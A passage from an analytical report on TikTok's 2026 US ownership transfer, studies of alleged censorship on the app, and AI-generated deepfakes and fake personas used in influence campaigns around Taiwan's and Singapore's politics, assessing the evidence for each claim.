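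| Decision | Who makes it since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Moderation rules and removals for American users | The joint venture |
| Ownership of the recommender | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture |
| Training the recommender on American data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Checking the code | The joint venture and Oracle |
| Selling advertisements and running the online shop | ByteDance's American companies |
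| Screening advertisements | Not specified by the founders |

Gordon (2026), in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, remarks that the deal looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years ago. Under that plan, which American officials rejected in 2022, Oracle would also have inspected the code while ByteDance kept the technology. The main difference is that ByteDance has now given up majority ownership.

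Critics from different camps think ByteDance kept too large a role in TikTok. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank hawkish on China, warned that control of the source code might still let ByteDance manipulate what the app shows (FDD, 2026). In March 2026 the lawyer Brendan Ballou filed *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), part of a lawsuit asking the federal appeals court in Washington to make the government rescind its approval of the deal. His clients are a former ByteDance employee, "John Doe", and two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors. Doe alleges that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and relies on ByteDance's staff, AI models and expenses software.

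Doe's account comes from inside the company, but ByteDance laid him off, he still holds its stock, and no court has tested what he alleges. Ballou's other evidence is easier to check. Apple's and Google's app stores listed a ByteDance subsidiary as the publisher of the American app, and Apple's identification number for it was the same in the United States as in Russia, Iraq, Serbia and Pakistan. The shared number shows that these countries have the same app, which casts doubt on the supposed separation, but it does not show that they share a recommender, because the ranking happens on servers and the app displays whatever the servers send.

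### Who screens the advertisements

The founders gave the venture authority over "trust and safety policies and content moderation" and left e-commerce, advertising and marketing with ByteDance's American companies. Screening advertisements for fraud falls into both categories, and the founders did not assign it to either side.

A company that both sells and screens advertising has a reason to be lenient, as the Reuters reporting on Meta's 95% threshold suggested. If ByteDance screens TikTok's US ads, it has the same incentive as before the sale. If the venture screens them, the revenue lost by rejecting a scammer may belong to another company, which ought to make the venture stricter. But the founders did not publish how the two companies share advertising revenue, so the venture may also have an interest in those sales.

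The sale is therefore a weak test of whether ownership affects scams, because the same company still sells the advertisements and the same kinds of fraudster still want to buy them. If an auditor found as many fake investment advertisements after January as before, that would fit the revenue explanation, but it would also be expected because the relevant owner had not changed.

Political deepfakes are different because they mostly appear as ordinary posts, and authority over those clearly moved to the venture. The venture now decides whether an AI-generated video of a Senate candidate confessing to bribery stays up in the United States. ByteDance could affect the video only through the recommender it licenses to the venture.

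This division can have the odd result that different companies review the same video depending on whether it is an ad. Suppose a fraudster has an AI-generated video of a famous businessman praising a fake fund. The venture moderates the video if he posts it from an ordinary account, but if he pays to promote it, ByteDance's companies take the money and may also review it.

Doe alleges that ByteDance staff, some of them in China, still receive aggregated data on American users for advertising and e-commerce. The founders promised that American data would stay protected in Oracle's cloud. The two could be consistent, since totals and averages can leave a secure system while individual records stay inside it.

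### Whether the venture has retrained the recommender

The founders also promised that the venture would retrain, test and update the recommender on American data. A recommender consists of code, which sets what the system tries to predict and which videos it may consider, and a very large set of numbers learned from records of what people watched. Retraining changes the numbers, so it could remove a bias that came from the old data, such as one caused by the viewing habits of people in other countries. It would not necessarily remove a rule in the code, and it would not affect a tool that lets employees promote or hold back videos by hand.

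Nobody outside the company knows how far the retraining has gone. In February, a TikTok spokeswoman told NPR that the company had not changed the algorithm since the new investors arrived, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). On 6 March, the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. In late May, Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, complained to the venture that it had released no timeline or progress report. The Office of Legal Counsel's July opinion describes the algorithm as already revised, but it cites the March letter as its source. None of these documents gives a date on which a retrained model went live.

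Markey asked the venture whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would keep supplying and monitoring it. If ByteDance handed over a single copy, its influence will fade as the venture rewrites the code. If ByteDance's engineers send regular updates, the venture has to catch anything harmful in each one. Markey gives the example of an urgent security fix with malicious code hidden in it. The venture could install the fix at once to protect users and risk missing the malicious code, or review it thoroughly first and leave users exposed.

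He also doubts that reviewing the code can find much. A Justice Department official told the courts in 2024 that the code had an estimated two billion lines and that Oracle thought reviewing it would take three years. Reviewing only the changes is far less work, and the venture may mean only this when it promises to check every line before release.

A 2022 law barred federal employees from using TikTok on their work devices if ByteDance, or a company it owned, had developed or provided the version. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the law did not cover the current version. It reasoned that ByteDance had not developed that version, because the venture was revising its most important component. It also reasoned that ByteDance, with a 19.9% stake, did not own the venture, because owning a company means controlling it. On 10 August the White House budget director lifted the restriction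 (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

The opinion is reasonable about shares, since a minority shareholder cannot normally overrule a board. But ByteDance's remaining influence over the feed comes mostly from having written the software, and retraining a model on new data does not amount to developing it. The government also relied on the venture's own description of its safeguards.

### The January 2026 censorship allegations

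Within days of the sale, users accused the new owners of censorship. Some said they could not post videos criticising President Trump or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that such videos got no views. Others said TikTok was suppressing posts about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis, or that political videos had vanished from their For You feeds. Some could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. People readily believed the accusations because Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of the President. Users downloaded rival apps, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an investigation.

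TikTok blamed a data centre outage. Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval and seven colleagues, several of them at New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics, checked this explanation in *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, published by Good Authority. They used keywords to track more than 100,000 public videos from 1 to 29 January. Some keywords were political: "ice", "alex pretti", "renee good" (a woman killed by an ICE agent), "trump" and "epstein". Others, such as "recipe" and "oscar", were not.

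The number of posts on every subject fell to almost zero on 25 January, three days after the transfer, and the number about ICE and the two shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political videos also collapsed and then began to recover. Censorship aimed at posts about ICE would not explain a drop in unrelated videos, such as recipes. The timing also fits the reported outage, which began around 4 a.m. Eastern time during a severe winter storm in northern Virginia, where Oracle has data centres.

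This is good evidence against the crudest version of the allegation. The political keywords fell and recovered along with the non-political ones, as would be expected in an outage and would be unlikely otherwise. The researchers measured views as well as posts, so their work is more useful than the hashtag counts that started the earlier dispute over China.

The researchers acknowledged that TikTok might have hidden a small number of posts without noticeably changing the totals, or held back anti-Trump videos while pro-Trump videos containing the same words took their place. They could not check the "Epstein" complaint because they had no access to private messages, and they could not see anyone's For You feed. The data end a week after the transfer, and the app was broken for part of that week. A sensible new owner with political aims would have waited longer before acting on them.

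Oracle's servers already hosted the American recommender under ByteDance, so a storm in Virginia could have caused much the same outage a year earlier. This weakens Ballou's argument that the outage happened because the President picked buyers for their connections, when Oracle had never run a large social network.

Guinaudeau and his colleagues argue that if people accuse a platform of favouring the government whatever it does, the platform loses little by actually doing it. They call this the "Suspect's Dividend". It is a reason to be careful with accusations, though Guinaudeau also told NPR that TikTok could claim almost anything about its algorithm and outsiders could not verify it.

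### The April 2026 audit of reach

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), of New York University Abu Dhabi, collected far more detailed data that spring. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, they asked whether TikTok was secretly reducing the reach of one side of a political argument, a practice known as shadow banning.

The researchers chose 67 accounts, with about 2,500 to 22 million followers, on both sides of three subjects: immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and the Palestinians. From 3 to 28 April, a program recorded the public counts of views, likes, comments, shares and saves on the accounts' recent videos every hour, collecting 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos. Three AI models classified which videos were about the three subjects, and the majority classifications agreed well with a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers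 measured reach as views per thousand followers.

When Ibrahim and Girmay pooled all the hourly observations, as many earlier studies had, they found what looked like overwhelming evidence of suppression, but the difference between the sides disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hours. For Israel and the Palestinians, the pooled p-value was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, which seems to rule out luck completely, because a p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by luck if there were no difference between the sides.

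The table reports an effect size, Cliff's delta. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pro-Trump (or pro-Israel) account has higher reach than a randomly chosen account from the opposing side, minus the probability that it has lower reach. A delta of zero means that neither side tends to have higher reach.

| What counts as one observation | Trump | Israel and the Palestinians |
|---|---|---|
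| One video in one hour | p too small for the computer to represent | p = 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |
| One video | Delta 0.40, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Delta 0.24, p = 0.0004 |
| One account | Delta 0.08, p = 0.71 | Delta 0.06, p = 0.81 |

The pooled analysis mistakenly counts the same thing many times, an error statisticians call pseudoreplication. A pollster who phoned 31 people every hour for a month would have thousands of answers but still only 31 respondents. Similarly, a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two o'clock, so the second reading adds hardly any information.

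There is a formula for how much information repeated readings contain:

Effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The relevant videos had 173,050 readings, about 184 each, but 98% of the variation was between videos rather than between hours for the same video. The effective sample is therefore about 960, roughly the number of videos. The videos about Trump came from only 31 accounts, and those about Israel and the Palestinians came from only 25.

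Ibrahim and Girmay checked this with a simulation. They randomly shuffled the accounts' political labels 3,000 times, so any difference between the sides was due to chance. The test on accounts found a significant difference 4% of the time, about as often as it should, while the pooled test found one 95% of the time.

The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one, and large accounts get fewer views per follower. Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic. The program first recorded pro-Israel videos a median of 128 hours after posting, compared with less than an hour for pro-Palestinian ones, so the comparison was often between older pro-Israel videos and newer pro-Palestinian ones.

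Repeated counting explains the implausible p-values but not everything in the table. For Trump, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08 when each account counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific accounts produced much of the difference between videos. Ibrahim and Girmay therefore also compared individual videos, adjusting for followers and age and allowing for similarities between videos from the same account. In this comparison, pro-Trump videos received roughly 2.3 times as many views, but with so few accounts this could easily be luck (p = 0.22 after a correction for small samples). This is far from proof that the new owners favour the President, but the comparison is worth repeating with more accounts.

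The researchers say they can rule out moderate-to-large suppression of whole accounts, which slightly overstates their result. For Trump, their 95% confidence interval for delta runs from −0.34 to 0.49. At 0.49, a pro-Trump account would outperform an anti-Trump account in about three of four pairings, which most people would consider a large bias. If TikTok cut one side's views by a third, this design would probably not detect it.

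The one clear difference the study found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos from the opposing sides. Ibrahim and Girmay think these videos' audiences are just more enthusiastic, and that people wrongly assume videos with enthusiastic audiences but ordinary reach are being suppressed. This is plausible, but a platform that showed videos mainly to existing fans would also produce many likes per view, so the finding is only weak evidence against suppression.

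The audit has bigger gaps as a test of the change of owner. All its data come from after the transfer, so there are no earlier data to compare them with. Only 11 accounts posted about immigration enforcement, too few to test the subject of the loudest complaints in January. The view counts are worldwide totals, but the venture controls only the American feed. If it had suppressed a video in the United States, views from abroad would have hidden part of the drop, especially for videos in Arabic.

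A better before-and-after test would be to repeat the audit of American recommendations from September 2025, four months before the sale, or the searches about the Uyghurs and Tibet that returned so few critical videos under ByteDance. If critical videos became much more common under the venture, especially without a similar change on Instagram and YouTube, that would be the best evidence so far that ByteDance had been holding them back.

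### AI-generated content and the 2026 midterms

The venture's first big test as a moderator was the congressional elections of November 2026. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises the plans the venture published on 5 October. The venture set up an Election Mission Control Center to spot threats and coordinate investigations. It promised to watch more closely for influence operations, misleading AI-generated content and false information, and to add protection for elected officials' accounts. An Election Center in the app offered official voting information.

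The measures Hutchinson describes are sensible and similar to what large platforms usually announce before elections, but they come without figures for how many deepfakes the venture found, how quickly it removed them or how many people had already seen them. The "transparency reporting" that the founders promised in January would need to include those figures. TikTok's written rules on AI content are already strict, so the venture's enforcement of them matters most.

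Some lawmakers thought platforms in general were doing less than before. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* that in October, Democrats responsible for intelligence and election oversight pressed social media companies and AI developers to strengthen their defences against deceptive AI content and foreign influence campaigns. Neither group of academics who studied the American app in 2026 separated AI-generated videos from filmed ones, so information about the venture's record on deepfakes comes, for now, from the venture itself.

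### Washington and Abu Dhabi in place of Beijing

TikTok's majority owner in the United States is now American. Several critics think the change replaced one government's influence with another's. New America's *Trump's TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* (2026) makes that case in its title. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told NPR that the divestiture law in effect let the President choose the new owners, so the company would have to prove that it was not biased in his favour.

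The President had leverage. From January 2025 he postponed the law's deadline five times, although Congress had allowed only one extension, and he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. Companies carrying the app faced a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, which Ballou calculates as $850 billion for 170 million users. So for a year TikTok could operate in the United States only because Apple, Google and Oracle trusted the President not to change his mind.

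Ballou also alleges that the White House steered the sale. According to the petition, a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt offered $20 billion, but the winners paid $14 billion. The petition claims that officials told McCourt's team the government, not ByteDance, would pick the buyer. It also lists the winners' ties to the President. Susquehanna's founder gave $16 million to a pro-Trump political committee, and Ellison hosted a Trump fundraiser that charged $100,000 a person. When the deal closed, Trump wrote that TikTok would be "an important Voice".

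These ties give the owners a motive to please the President, and he has ways to reward them. For example, the Ellison family's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN, needed his administration's approval. An American official who ordered TikTok to hide criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the venture could sue, whereas ByteDance has no comparable protection from Beijing. The greater danger in the United States is that the owners might hide such criticism voluntarily, leaving no order for a court to strike down.

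The venture has also sought favor with the administration through lobbying, as most large companies do. In April it hired a Republican firm whose team includes former officials from Trump's first-term State Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok US Adds New Trio of Trump-Linked Lobbyists From Valcour* (2026). Critics saw the government's change of position as more significant. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) argued that official concerns about the app had disappeared once Trump's friends held a controlling stake.

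The United Arab Emirates has a smaller but more direct interest. Its sovereign wealth fund backs MGX, which owns 15% of the venture, and MGX's David Scott sits on the venture's board and security committee. The divestiture law names four countries, and the Emirates is not one of them, so the law would not limit MGX's share. According to the petition, MGX also paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by the Trump family's business, which then earned interest on the money.

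One director out of seven cannot set moderation policy, and nobody has produced evidence that the Emirates tried to, though nobody seems to have looked. A simple test would be to track videos critical of the Emirati government the way the New York University team tracked videos about ICE.

China's government also had a say in the sale. When he announced the deal, Trump thanked President Xi for "ultimately, approving" it. If Beijing could have blocked the sale of an American business to American investors, it had real power over ByteDance. It used that power over the terms of the sale, which is different from using it to control what Americans see.

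The courts may still reopen the arrangement. In *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, the government asked the appeals court to dismiss the challenge, and on 20 July 2026 the court referred that request to the judges who would hear the case (Vamshidhar and Ligon, 2026). If the challengers eventually win, the judges would have to decide whether a licensed algorithm counts as the kind of cooperation Congress prohibited.

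## AI-generated political videos aimed at Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan allows a comparison that the sale of TikTok's American business did not, because its voters use Chinese-owned and American-owned platforms side by side. Campaigns against politicians whom Beijing dislikes have run on both kinds of platform during two recent elections. If Chinese ownership matters, hostile videos should stay up longer or reach more people on TikTok than on Facebook, YouTube or Threads, Meta's text-based platform.

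Beijing's preferences are also clearer in Taiwanese elections than in American ones. China claims Taiwan as its territory and refuses to deal with the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects the claim. The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), is friendlier to China. Taiwan elected a president and legislature on 13 January 2024, and mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026.

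### How videos moved between platforms in 2024

Douyin and TikTok are separate apps, so a Douyin video reaches TikTok only if somebody posts it there. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP traced four anti-DPP videos from Douyin to TikTok (Wang and Cheng, 2024, *Taiwan voters face flood of pro-China disinformation*). One, which appeared on both apps on 19 December 2023, showed people criticising the DPP's presidential candidate, Lai Ching-te, over a railway project. Copies of the four videos drew hundreds of thousands of views on TikTok, and one had nearly 20 times as many views there as on Douyin. The captions used simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan.

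The videos probably came from the mainland, but this does not implicate ByteDance. Anyone can save a Douyin video and upload it to TikTok or YouTube. The larger audience on TikTok is unsurprising too, since that is where ByteDance's Taiwanese users are. To find out whether TikTok's recommender favoured these videos, AFP would have needed to compare them with similar videos attacking the KMT. (TikTok pays AFP to check videos for it, which gives AFP a reason to be gentle with the company, though these findings were hardly flattering.)

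American platforms carried the same kind of material. WFDD's *Fake social media accounts are targeting Taiwan's presidential election* reports that the research firm Graphika found more than 800 fake Facebook accounts reposting Chinese-language TikTok and YouTube videos about Taiwanese politics. The operators used domestic stories, such as a controversy over imported eggs, to make the KMT's opponents look corrupt and incompetent. Graphika noticed mistakes in their written Hoklo (Taiwanese) slang and doubted that they spoke the language fluently, but it could not link the accounts to any specific actor (Taipei Times, 2023).

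In the most direct attribution of 2023, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau traced a YouTube account called "TrueTJL" to an internet address in mainland China. On 22 December the account had posted an AI-generated video claiming that Lai had once been a secret informant. The bureau announced its finding three days later, when it also reported the video for removal, according to a summary on the fact-checking site Cofacts. It said only that it could not rule out a foreign influence operation. An address in China is better evidence of a mainland connection than simplified characters, but it does not identify the person or agency using it.

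Two groups originating in China also tried to influence Taiwan's vote, according to *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. The think tank linked one of them to Spamouflage, the name it uses for the Chinese Communist Party's largest network of fake accounts.

*Seeing is not believing*, Li's article for the Taiwan FactCheck Center, found that a month before the vote, most false images and videos were edited photographs or old footage in a misleading context. There were only a few deepfakes, including a November video with altered audio in which Lai seemed to praise his Beijing-friendly opponents. Li's *Seeing is not believing (part II)* covers the AI-generated videos that circulated in the last weeks of the campaign.

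### The 105 videos reported to TikTok

Taiwan's Central Election Commission reported 105 videos to TikTok as suspected election misinformation. By 22 January 2024, TikTok had removed 54 and was still investigating the other 51, according to the Taipei Times. The commission did not say how many were AI-generated.

Only ten of the reports came before the election, so the commission reported at least 44 of the 54 removed videos on election day or later, too late to make much difference. TikTok was not solely to blame, because the commission announced its formal reporting channel with the company on 18 January, five days after the vote.

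Those 44 or more videos came down within nine days of the commission's reports. Nine days is the upper limit, and typical removals could have taken a few hours. The figure also excludes the time between posting and reporting.

TikTok removed about half of the 105 videos, which is slight evidence that it was not under orders to protect anti-DPP videos, since a company under such orders could easily have kept them all under review. The evidence is only slight because removing a video after an election does very little harm to the home state's interests, and because the figures do not show which side the videos attacked.

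YouTube would be the obvious comparison. False claims of vote fraud were a prominent theme in 2024, and popular YouTube influencers helped amplify propaganda, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Researchers could have tracked the same vote-rigging videos on TikTok and YouTube to compare how long each copy stayed up and how many people saw it. The commission's figures cover only TikTok. It said other major platforms had also been in touch but did not name them, so there is no YouTube removal rate to compare with TikTok's 51%.

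### The "noxparable" deepfakes

Deepfakes of Taiwanese politicians became much more common after the presidential election. From October 2024, the Taiwan FactCheck Center saw large numbers of them on Douyin and TikTok (馬, *于北辰、王瑞德互相舉報台獨*). Most combined real footage with a fake voice. In one, Yu Pei-chen, a retired general, seemed to say that he would surrender if Chinese troops landed. Clips of Yu spread from Chinese sites to Facebook and the messaging app LINE, and other videos then quoted the invented statements as real.

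The largest known set of these videos appeared before Taiwan's 2026 local elections. *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026) summarises an investigation by BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and The Reporter, a Taiwanese non-profit news outlet, which found more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP. Most carried the watermark "noxparable" or came from accounts of that name. Since May 2025 the videos had drawn tens of millions of views across several platforms, more than half of them in the four months before the vote.

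The main targets were President Lai, his predecessor Tsai Ing-wen, and Puma Shen, a prominent critic of Beijing who was the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. Some videos claimed that Lai held an American green card and would abandon Taiwan in a war, which his office called completely untrue. The most widely shared one put Shen's face on a man taking drugs, and Shen took legal action over it. Others mocked their targets, for instance by showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform. The same network portrayed some KMT candidates favorably.

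The journalists gave several reasons for linking the network to China:

- Some of the accounts had ties to a Chinese company called Borderless, which Taiwan's National Security Bureau had previously accused of running influence operations.
- Accounts posing as Taiwanese used simplified characters, and most of the accounts listed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong.
- The accounts posted mainly during office hours, which suggests paid staff.

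The link to Borderless matters most because it points to a particular organisation, though it relies partly on an accusation by Taiwan's own intelligence agency. The office hours show that someone was doing this as a job, but not where, because Taiwan and China share a time zone. The evidence as a whole makes a Chinese operation likely. It is harder to tell whether a government department commissioned it, since a private firm could also be trying to impress officials or earn money from views.

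### Fake accounts on Threads

Threads is unusually popular in Taiwan, which has made it a new target for Chinese influence operations, according to *Washington Post* reporting summarised in 徐's *台灣人超愛用Threads！華郵揭全球罕見現象 成中國資訊戰新目標* (2026). In the weeks before the November 2026 vote, Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, according to internal government reports seen by Reuters, whose story AsiaOne republished as *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026).

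Almost all the accounts were less than four months old. Officials analysed 2,400 of them and found that 74% listed China as their location, about 25% listed no location and 1% listed Russia. The accounts formed 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers, so somebody had probably created them in batches. The officials concluded that the operators were in "China or Russia" and probably wanted to influence the election.

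This is good evidence that the accounts were registered in bulk, but rather weak evidence of a state operation. Ordinary spammers also create accounts in batches, and an operation trying to pass as Taiwanese would have little reason to list its location as China.

Meta removed the accounts and said its systems had already disabled many of them. Its spokesperson said none of these "low-quality fake accounts" had posted about the election and most had no followers. A Taiwanese official said accounts had posed as ordinary Taiwanese interested in fortune-telling, then one day attacked the government and announced that they would give up voting. Both descriptions could be accurate if Meta caught most of the accounts before they changed their behaviour.

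If so, the removals prevented some future exposure but ended almost no existing exposure, because hardly anyone was seeing the accounts. A few successful accounts can matter far more. On 4 December, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese organisation that studies Chinese influence operations, reported that posts from just 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts had drawn more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). That is about 250,000 views per account, and slightly more than one view for each of Taiwan's 23 million people. These accounts, which were mostly critical of the DPP, do not fit Meta's description of worthless accounts without followers.

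Officials also told Meta about some 260 accounts that spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly attacking DPP politicians and policies. The videos attracted 2.35 million interactions, such as comments and shares, or roughly 1,100 each. Some spread the claim that Shen bullied people as a student, which he denies. It is unclear whether Meta removed these accounts, because its statement that the reported accounts had not posted about the election cannot apply to them. It is also unclear how many of the videos belonged to the noxparable set.

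### AI personas and the people running them

Some operators put much more work into each account. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, working with Doublethink Lab, studied accounts that posted about food, animals and celebrities and gradually introduced support for unification with China. Some spent months posting provocative AI-generated images on Instagram before turning to politics on Threads as the election approached, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026). Taiwanese officials had told Reuters that they found no accounts on Instagram like the ones they reported on Threads. The Vanderbilt findings suggest that the officials were either looking for a different kind of account or missed some.

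The researchers used a program that compares language patterns, tone and word choice to distinguish people from automated accounts. In October and November they found traditional inauthentic activity, AI-powered inauthentic activity and a mixture of the two, in which people wrote the posts and AI made the pictures. Some accounts pretended to support the DPP while interacting with pro-China accounts in ways that amplified Beijing's message.

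A program like this can suggest that a machine wrote a post, but it can't identify the operator's country. The case for a link to China depends on what the accounts promoted and which accounts they interacted with. *Personas falsas impulsionadas por IA estão em ação nas eleições de Taiwan* (Barnes, 2026) describes the suspected operators as groups aligned with the Chinese government, which is less specific than naming the government itself. The project began after researchers discovered that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was developing AI tools for disinformation. They had previously found GoLaxy exploring messages tailored to people with particular views, but the new study found no evidence of such targeting in Taiwan.

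*China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post by a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles, that accidentally included part of an AI prompt. The prompt was for an article of up to 500 words in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but it remained in the post's editing history. The article was clearly aimed at Taiwanese readers, but the prompt does not show who ordered it.

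In March 2026 Meta reported removing a network that originated in China and criticised Taiwan's ruling party through several Facebook pages. Its operators routed their connections through Taiwan to look local, and spent about $15,000 on advertisements, paying in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwan dollars. This attribution is stronger than one based on a profile's listed location, because Meta has records that outsiders lack, and the payments partly revealed where the operators were from. The address behind a YouTube account can similarly mislead investigators, making a foreign operator look local or a local one look foreign.

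Suspicions of Chinese involvement can go beyond the available evidence. *Fake Facebook posts linked to China election influence* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports an expert's warning in June that a coordinated Facebook campaign might be a Chinese trial run for the November elections. In *Tackling doubt and distrust*, Chew (2026) reports that a senior police official said in November that it was hard to tell whether election disinformation came from China, because the people behind it hid their connections.

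Much of the election disinformation in Taiwan was domestic. By 16 November the police had handled 251 cases and referred 145 for further investigation, involving 193 Taiwanese suspects. These figures exaggerate the domestic share, because the police can identify suspects in Taiwan much more easily than suspects in China. But people in Taiwan also make deepfakes. In July Wei Chun-yu, a satirist and former KMT official, promoted a protest over contaminated cooking oil with a YouTube video in which an AI voice almost identical to Lai's introduced itself as a carcinogen. The video was still online in October, according to *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* (Lin, 2026).

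### Did TikTok behave differently?

Chinese operators evidently do not need a Chinese-owned platform. *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026) reports that the National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million disputed or false items from China in the first nine months of 2026, up about 48% from 1.69 million a year earlier. The bureau said they spread mainly on online forums and social media platforms, including the American-owned Facebook, Threads and YouTube. The total counts items, not how many people saw them, and "disputed" is a broad category. But these findings fit officials' explanation for the activity on Threads, that operators go where the Taiwanese audience is.

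Operators spent months building personas on Instagram, which also suggests that they could not simply rely on TikTok's recommender to deliver their message. However, a government that controlled TikTok might still use Instagram and Threads to reach people who avoid Chinese apps.

The available figures are not enough to determine whether TikTok treated hostile videos more gently. The closest comparison is between what officials reported to TikTok in 2024 and what they reported to Meta in 2026.

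| | TikTok, January 2024 | Threads, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by officials | 105 videos | Nearly 2,700 accounts |
| Removed | 54, with 51 under review | All, many before Meta received the report |
| Views before removal | Unknown | Probably few, as most accounts had no followers |
| Time from report to removal | Up to nine days for videos reported after the vote | A few weeks at most |
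| Time from posting to removal | Unknown | Unknown |

Meta removed everything and TikTok only half, but Chinese ownership may not explain the difference. Meta was judging accounts with no followers and machine-like names, which is easy, while TikTok was judging whether videos contained election misinformation, which can involve political disputes. The TikTok figure was also recorded a few days after most of the reports, and the two cases are almost three years apart.

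Taiwan's deepfake law could have produced better data. Since 2023, a candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake has been able to ask the police to examine it. If the police confirm it is fake, the candidate can demand its removal, and the platform has two days to comply or face a fine. Every request goes to the election commission, so the commission could have compared how well TikTok, YouTube and Meta met the deadline.

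As of May 2026 it had received no requests, Lin found. The commission had reported the 105 TikTok videos itself, through a separate channel. One reason is that the law protects only candidates and the parties to recall votes, and only from the official election notice, usually 40 to 120 days before the vote. Lai and Tsai, two of the main targets of the videos, were not running in 2026. Another reason is that the police must be sure a video is fake. In a 2023 case, they could not conclusively show that a video of a senior official entering a hotel was inauthentic. Taiwan's separate laws on sexual and scam deepfakes have been used more.

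The noxparable videos offer the best chance to test whether Chinese ownership made a difference. They have a common style and a watermark that makes them easy to find, and they ran on several platforms at once during the same campaign. Researchers could track copies of each video on TikTok, Facebook, YouTube and Threads, recording how long they stayed up and how their views compared with those of ordinary videos from accounts of similar size. The tens of millions of views that the journalists reported are a combined total for all the platforms. Nobody appears to have published a breakdown by platform, or any other comparison of views and takedown delays for the same videos, so the Taiwan campaigns do not settle the question.

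### AI presenters and false claims about Singapore

TikTok has also carried political falsehoods about countries with which Beijing has no similar dispute. In July 2026 the Singaporean broadcaster CNA found about 500 TikTok videos making false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, many presented by AI-generated women (*AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok*, 2026). The videos had more than 3 million views in total, or about 6,000 each, compared with at least several tens of thousands for the comparable deepfakes.

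Weak law is a less convincing explanation in Singapore than in Taiwan, because TikTok has a headquarters in Singapore and a 2019 law lets ministers order platforms to correct or block false statements. Ease of production probably explains more. One person can use AI presenters to make hundreds of videos, while moderators have to check claims about local politics one by one.

The 500 videos are weak evidence about ownership because there is no comparable count for YouTube or Facebook. It would also be harder to explain why Beijing would order them protected than why it would order protection for videos attacking the DPP. The creators of the 500 videos could have had a political aim or just wanted to attract viewers.

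### Beijing's denials and the effect on voters

Beijing has consistently denied interfering in Taiwan's elections. It dismissed the allegations in 2024 as "rumours and hype", and its Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond when Reuters asked about the Threads accounts or the National Security Bureau's figures in 2026. Such denials are weak evidence either way, and the bureau works for a government led by the party the videos attack.

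There is little evidence that the campaigns changed votes. ASPI judged that the 2024 operations probably had a minimal effect on the result, and credited Taiwan's civil society and government warnings. GIJN likewise concluded that fact-checkers, the media and election authorities had largely repelled the false claims, partly by warning people about them in advance. Lai won the presidency, though the DPP lost its legislative majority. Both assessments are informed opinions, not measurements. Lai might have won by more without the videos, and nobody ran a survey that could separate their effect from that of everything else in the campaign.

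The experiment in which pro-China influencers improved Americans' views of China may not apply to Taiwan either, because Taiwanese voters have heard Beijing's arguments for decades and have firmer opinions about them.

Changing votes may not have been the main aim. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that the accounts tried to make people "grow disgusted with democracy" and stay at home, and did not necessarily promote particular candidates. Experts Chew interviewed also worried more about trust than about the election result. One example was a set of online posters that praised Shen extravagantly on Facebook fan pages in October. A Taipei city councillor from a rival party then implied that Shen's campaign had paid for them.

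## Taiwan's block of Xiaohongshu over fraud

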